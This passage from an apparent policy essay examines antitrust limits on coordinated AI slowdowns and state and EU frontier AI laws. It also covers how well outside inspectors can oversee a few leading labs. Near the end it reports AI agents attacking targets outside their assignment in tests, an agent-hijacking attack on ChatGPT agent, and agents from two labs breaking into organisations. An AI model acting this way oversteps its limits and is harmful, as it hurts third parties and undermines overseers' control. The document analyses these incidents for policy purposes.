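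No court had ruled on the main claims by mid-November. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the case and send them to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate them (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that procedural ruling gives little indication of who will win. The suit may already discourage cooperation, because any lawyer advising a lab on a joint pause can now point to it.

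### Do the labs need an exemption?

Amodei wants the government to help labs negotiate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, also said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today. The two labs may have different activities in mind. OpenAI doesn't need a waiver to discuss testing standards, but Amodei's second step includes limits on development.

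Current and former antitrust officials from both parties are mostly against an exemption, as Mondaq reports:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work. He offered a meeting to any lab with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.
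- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden, said that existing law already covers dangerous products and contains no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that companies don't have to coordinate to make their products safe, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Kanter's argument is convincing when applied to shared testing and warnings about attacks, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that a lab acting alone will lose to a less careful rival. If that worry is justified, labs may need to coordinate how fast they develop AI, and none of the four officials said that this would be legal. Woodward may not be the one to decide whether it is. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*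 (2026).

The White House accord may offer some practical protection. Its signatories promise to "meet regularly" to develop safety standards, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies for holding meetings that the president had endorsed. But the accord isn't legally binding, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses, so it can't change the Sherman Act or prevent a subscriber from suing. It also doesn't mention slowing down, only standards and best practices.

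### The fear of locking in the leaders

Smaller developers have a more direct objection. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian lab Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown "would lock in the advantage" of the few labs that already have the most computing power, money and customers. The AI search company Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position. Both spoke to NPR for WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. David Bellamy, who works on open models at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared that a freeze would keep it there.

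Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, thought companies shut out in this way would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. Inflection and Adept lost most of their key people to larger companies without any slowdown, so a freeze could speed up consolidation that had already begun.

The American Conservative goes further and calls the plan a cartel. It compares Amodei's proposals to those of Gerard Swope, the General Electric president who wanted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high during the Great Depression. It also argues that the plan would let AI companies spend less on new models without fear that a rival would overtake them.

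This is partly true. Anthropic spent more than a third of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of its models. But long contracts for computing power would keep the labs from cutting most of this spending quickly, and a pause would give their customers fewer reasons to pay more. The proposal would probably help the leaders against smaller rivals, but whether it would make them richer overall is less clear.

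Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be sincere and agrees that commercial pressure is driving a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the leading company set the pace, particularly when it is preparing to sell shares. His objection holds even if Amodei is right about the danger. Opponents of a slowdown also have interests at stake, since Cohere and Perplexity want time to catch up and Nvidia earns more when labs buy more chips.

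### Freezing the ranking or binding everyone

Whether a slowdown locks in the leaders depends on who has to slow down and when. The lock-in objection applies when the followers have to stop too. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed, every other developer could use the time to catch up. That would help less careful developers as much as it would help Cohere and Bellamy's institute.

If everyone stops for a year, a developer that was six months behind the leader, like Bellamy's institute, is still six months behind. Customers have also had another year to get used to the leader's product.

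Suppose that instead of a freeze, a rule requires any developer whose model reaches a certain level of hacking ability to pass safety tests before going further. The leader reaches that level in January and takes four months to pass, so it resumes in May. The follower keeps working at full speed and reaches the same level in July. If it also takes four months to pass, it resumes in November and is six months behind again. If it has prepared better and takes only one month, it resumes in August and has halved the gap to three months. This rule slows every developer at the same capability level, but it still lets a newcomer overtake and rewards developers for being good at safety.

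Amodei seems to prefer something close to this. In his September essay, as quoted by The American Conservative, he called regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation. A law would also avoid the antitrust problem, but Trump's opposition made one unlikely in the short term.

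Rules that apply to everyone can still favour large companies. A $100 million audit takes 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, and half from one that earns $200 million. The newsletter aicentral, in *Incumbent Advantage*, argues that the signatories of the White House accord would benefit in this way if Congress made it law, because they already have the safety teams and board committees it describes. Lawmakers could avoid much of this advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models, since a developer that can spend billions of dollars training one can probably afford the audit.

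No amount of money would let open-weight developers comply with a rule that required them to be able to switch off a dangerous model after release, since they can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Even if the rule applied to every developer, it would effectively ban releasing open weights. That may be justified if the models are dangerous enough, but three companies that keep their best models closed are poorly placed to make the decision. Under the plan for their standards body, those companies would write the tests that determine which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry already fear that the body will keep open developers out.

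## Does having few firms make outside oversight easier?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start their standards body without government supervision, but by December 2026 three American states and the European Union had laws aimed at the developers of the largest AI models. British and American government institutes were also testing those models. This work is manageable because there are so few developers. But the companies know far more about their models than the officials who supervise them, and the US federal government, which has the most power over the companies, has been reluctant to use it.

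### The case for a short list

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the United States license frontier models much as it does new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model above a certain size. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and plan experiments to test each one. The developer could sell the model only after the regulator had checked the results. Such a scheme is practical partly because dangerous models cost so much to train that there are few to license. It would also make developers share what they know, because a company that withheld its test results would get no licence.

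None of the American and European laws described below requires a licence, but any inspector can cover a few developers more easily than many. A team that needs three weeks to test a model can test about 17 a year. That is enough for five developers releasing three models each, but not for the 149 foundation models released in 2023.

Compute is a simple way for regulators to decide which models to look at. The three states set their threshold at 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for an H100, a developer with 100,000 chips would cross the threshold in about 29 days, while a university with 500 would need almost 16 years. Developers can therefore work out before training whether the law will apply to them.

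A company would struggle to hide a purchase of 100,000 chips, because its suppliers would know about it. But regulators can't tell from outside how the chips are being used, so they rely on developers to report how much computation they have used.

Oversight is also easier because the five labs with the most compute all belong to American companies. One federal law could bind them all, including Google DeepMind's researchers in London. Many of the leading companies have their headquarters in California (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*), which put a single state in an unusually strong position to regulate them.

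### Four laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a similar bill that had attracted heavy lobbying, according to the legislative-tracking firm MultiState (2025). New York and Illinois based their laws largely on California's.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety policy; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
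| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file ownership details with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; safety policies and audits from January 2028) | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026) | All providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

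California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

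A large developer must explain in its policy how it tests for these risks, and summarise the results when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. Outsiders rarely see this internal use, and a lab can use a powerful model for months before selling it. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the authorities, and the developer must not punish them for it.

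New York weakened its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The version signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended version does not require one. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

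In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

California also considered annual audits, which an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that revive part of the idea. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates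 a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

### Which developers do the laws reach?

The laws don't name any companies, so the next table applies their thresholds to what is publicly known about the main developers. Some entries are therefore estimates.

| Developer | Heavier duties in the three states | Heavier duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes, for models they offer in Europe |
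| Safe Superintelligence | No, while it has little or no revenue | No, until it offers a model in Europe |
| Mistral | Probably not yet | Yes, for its largest models |
| Alibaba | If it trains a model above the threshold and the states can enforce their laws against it | If it offers a large enough model in Europe |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | The same, and only if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same as Alibaba |

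Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars but nothing to sell, shows the weakness of a revenue test. If it trained a model above the threshold, it would have to report critical incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety policy or tell California about the dangers of its internal work. New York's original law defined large developers by compute, so it could have covered such a lab. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left that problem to later laws.

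Three states may be enough to set a national standard for the five leading labs. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up that much business, or to run a separate safety programme for the other 47 states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national rule.

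The penalties are a weaker part of the system. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1 million every 16 minutes. A developer that repeatedly ignored the law would face multiple fines, bad publicity and anxious customers, but the fines alone would hardly affect its decisions. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $30 billion could face a $900 million fine. The European Commission can also order a developer to take a general-purpose model off the market, which none of the three state laws allows.

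The EU's lower threshold covers more models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which would put the model above the European threshold but well below the American one. Changes to the EU AI Act in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not its requirements for general-purpose models.

Congress hasn't passed a comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of changes that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published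 the full text.

### What inspectors can see

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, can test models mainly because the developers let them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI's predecessor access to their major new models before and after release. OpenAI says it also gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning produced by its misuse-monitoring system.

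This kind of access lets an institute measure things that ordinary users can't. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI decided whether to release Astra, and the institute published these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began.

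Evaluators working inside the labs, as Amodei proposed, could watch a model being developed instead of receiving a finished version for a few weeks. But the labs choose and pay these evaluators. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth an average of $200 million a year, which gives Accenture a strong reason to want it renewed.

| Overseer | What it can see | Who grants access | Can the developer withdraw it? |
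|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | New models, sometimes before release and without safeguards | The developer, by voluntary agreement | Yes |
| Evaluators inside labs | Ongoing work, to the extent the contract allows | The developer, by contract | Yes, by ending the contract or not renewing it |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Enough to judge whether the developer complies with the rules on safety policies | State law | No, but the developer chooses the auditor |
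| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if the documents aren't enough | EU law | Not while it offers the model in Europe |

The overseers with the most access to unreleased models are also the ones developers can most easily remove. Because there are so few labs, people would notice and be suspicious if one removed its overseers. This offers some protection, but it depends on public attention.

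### Regulators who need the firms

Under all three state laws, a developer writes the safety policy that the state holds it to. It can change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this, provided Anthropic published an explanation. An auditor in Illinois will have the same problem, because a developer can comply fully with a weak policy.

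Much of the information will also stay secret. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and critical incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of these reports without company names. But if only five companies could have had an accident, a few details might identify the one that did, so officials may have to leave out details that would make the summary useful.

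The agencies that receive the reports have little background in AI. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's will go to a new office in its financial regulator. The federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 7 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. To hire people who understand frontier models, an agency has to compete with the labs' salaries.

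Congress increasingly hears about AI from the industry. The number of witnesses who testified about AI rose from five in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Companies supplied 37 per cent of the 2025 witnesses and universities 15 per cent. Stanford HAI says the companies' share had been 13 per cent, though that can't be the figure for 2017 alone, when only five witnesses testified. Company testimony isn't necessarily wrong, but legislators also need experts from outside the companies who can identify errors in it.

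Firms will also partly fund their regulators, because New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the states' programmes. This is safer than developers paying evaluators through private contracts, because they can't withhold the money when they dislike a regulator's decision.

### Lobbying by a small group

Economists have long argued that small groups lobby more effectively than large ones. Suppose that weakening a safety rule saves five companies $1 billion each and costs 300 million people $20 each. The public loses $6 billion and the companies gain only $5 billion, but no one person would hire a lobbyist to avoid losing $20.

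State AI bills have often become weaker by their final versions. Early proposals in California included audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but neither survived, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that two industry groups opposed SB 53 and that three more, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless it was amended. Trade associations also opposed the voluntary scheme in SB 813.

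This is circumstantial evidence that lobbying worked. New York's amendments also brought its law into line with California's, which is a reasonable goal in itself. The industry doesn't always win, since Illinois passed its audit requirement only months after New York dropped one.

Rival labs also disagree about regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the trade groups resisted it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Unless all five competitors want the same thing, legislators can hear one contradict another, which would be impossible with a monopolist.

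They often want a single national rule. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that smaller businesses can least afford to follow different rules in each state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But that argument has little force against SB 53 and the laws based on it, because they place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

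### When Washington doesn't want to regulate

A single government that can regulate all the leading labs can also decide not to. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later told a panel that he would try again in the next session.

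The administration has also tried to discourage other states. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled.

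Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have an internal team and an outside auditor, monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and form an independent board committee to oversee the results.

The small number of firms made the accord possible, since the president could gather almost all of the leading American developers in one room. But it has no penalties, and it doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. Illinois requires a similar audit but adds a fine and a public summary. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps", and Congress could later make them binding. Unless it does, a company that stopped taking part would risk little beyond displeasing the president.

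The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. Unlike the accord, an FTC investigation can include legal demands for documents and testimony. Having few firms helps here too, because a small team of investigators can cover the whole industry.

But the FTC's main powers concern unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. It can punish a lab for misleading customers about a model's safety, but it has no general authority to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. In July, while investigating the labs, the agency also tried to limit some of the states' power to regulate them, arguing in a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict.

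Congressional oversight of AI companies may increase in January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, but any new law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

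Other governments can do little about this. Britain has a respected testing institute but no frontier AI law, so it relies on American companies to cooperate voluntarily. The EU has a large market and can impose heavy fines, but its strongest sanction, a sales ban, would also take a useful product away from European businesses. The developer could still train the model and sell it in the United States. A European ban also wouldn't help if a dangerous model escaped control in an American data centre.

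### A flaw found and a break-in missed

In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

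CAISI could study the product closely partly because it had only a few developers to cover. But OpenAI had invited CAISI in and wanted to fix the flaws as much as CAISI did, because customers wouldn't trust an agent that strangers could take over. The case shows that outside experts can find problems a lab has missed, but not what would have happened if the fix had meant delaying an important product for six months.

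The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of outside oversight. California had almost all the conditions that supporters of oversight want: very few developers, most of them based in the state, and a law requiring them to report critical incidents. Yet the first public warning came from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations in incidents going back to April.

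SB 53 may not have required either company to report these break-ins. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-ins caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met that description. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one.

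The number of developers made little difference to this failure, because the same definition would have left the same gap in California's law with five developers or fifty. Having few developers would make a reported break-in easier to investigate, but the law first has to require someone to report it. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the legislature didn't ask it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.
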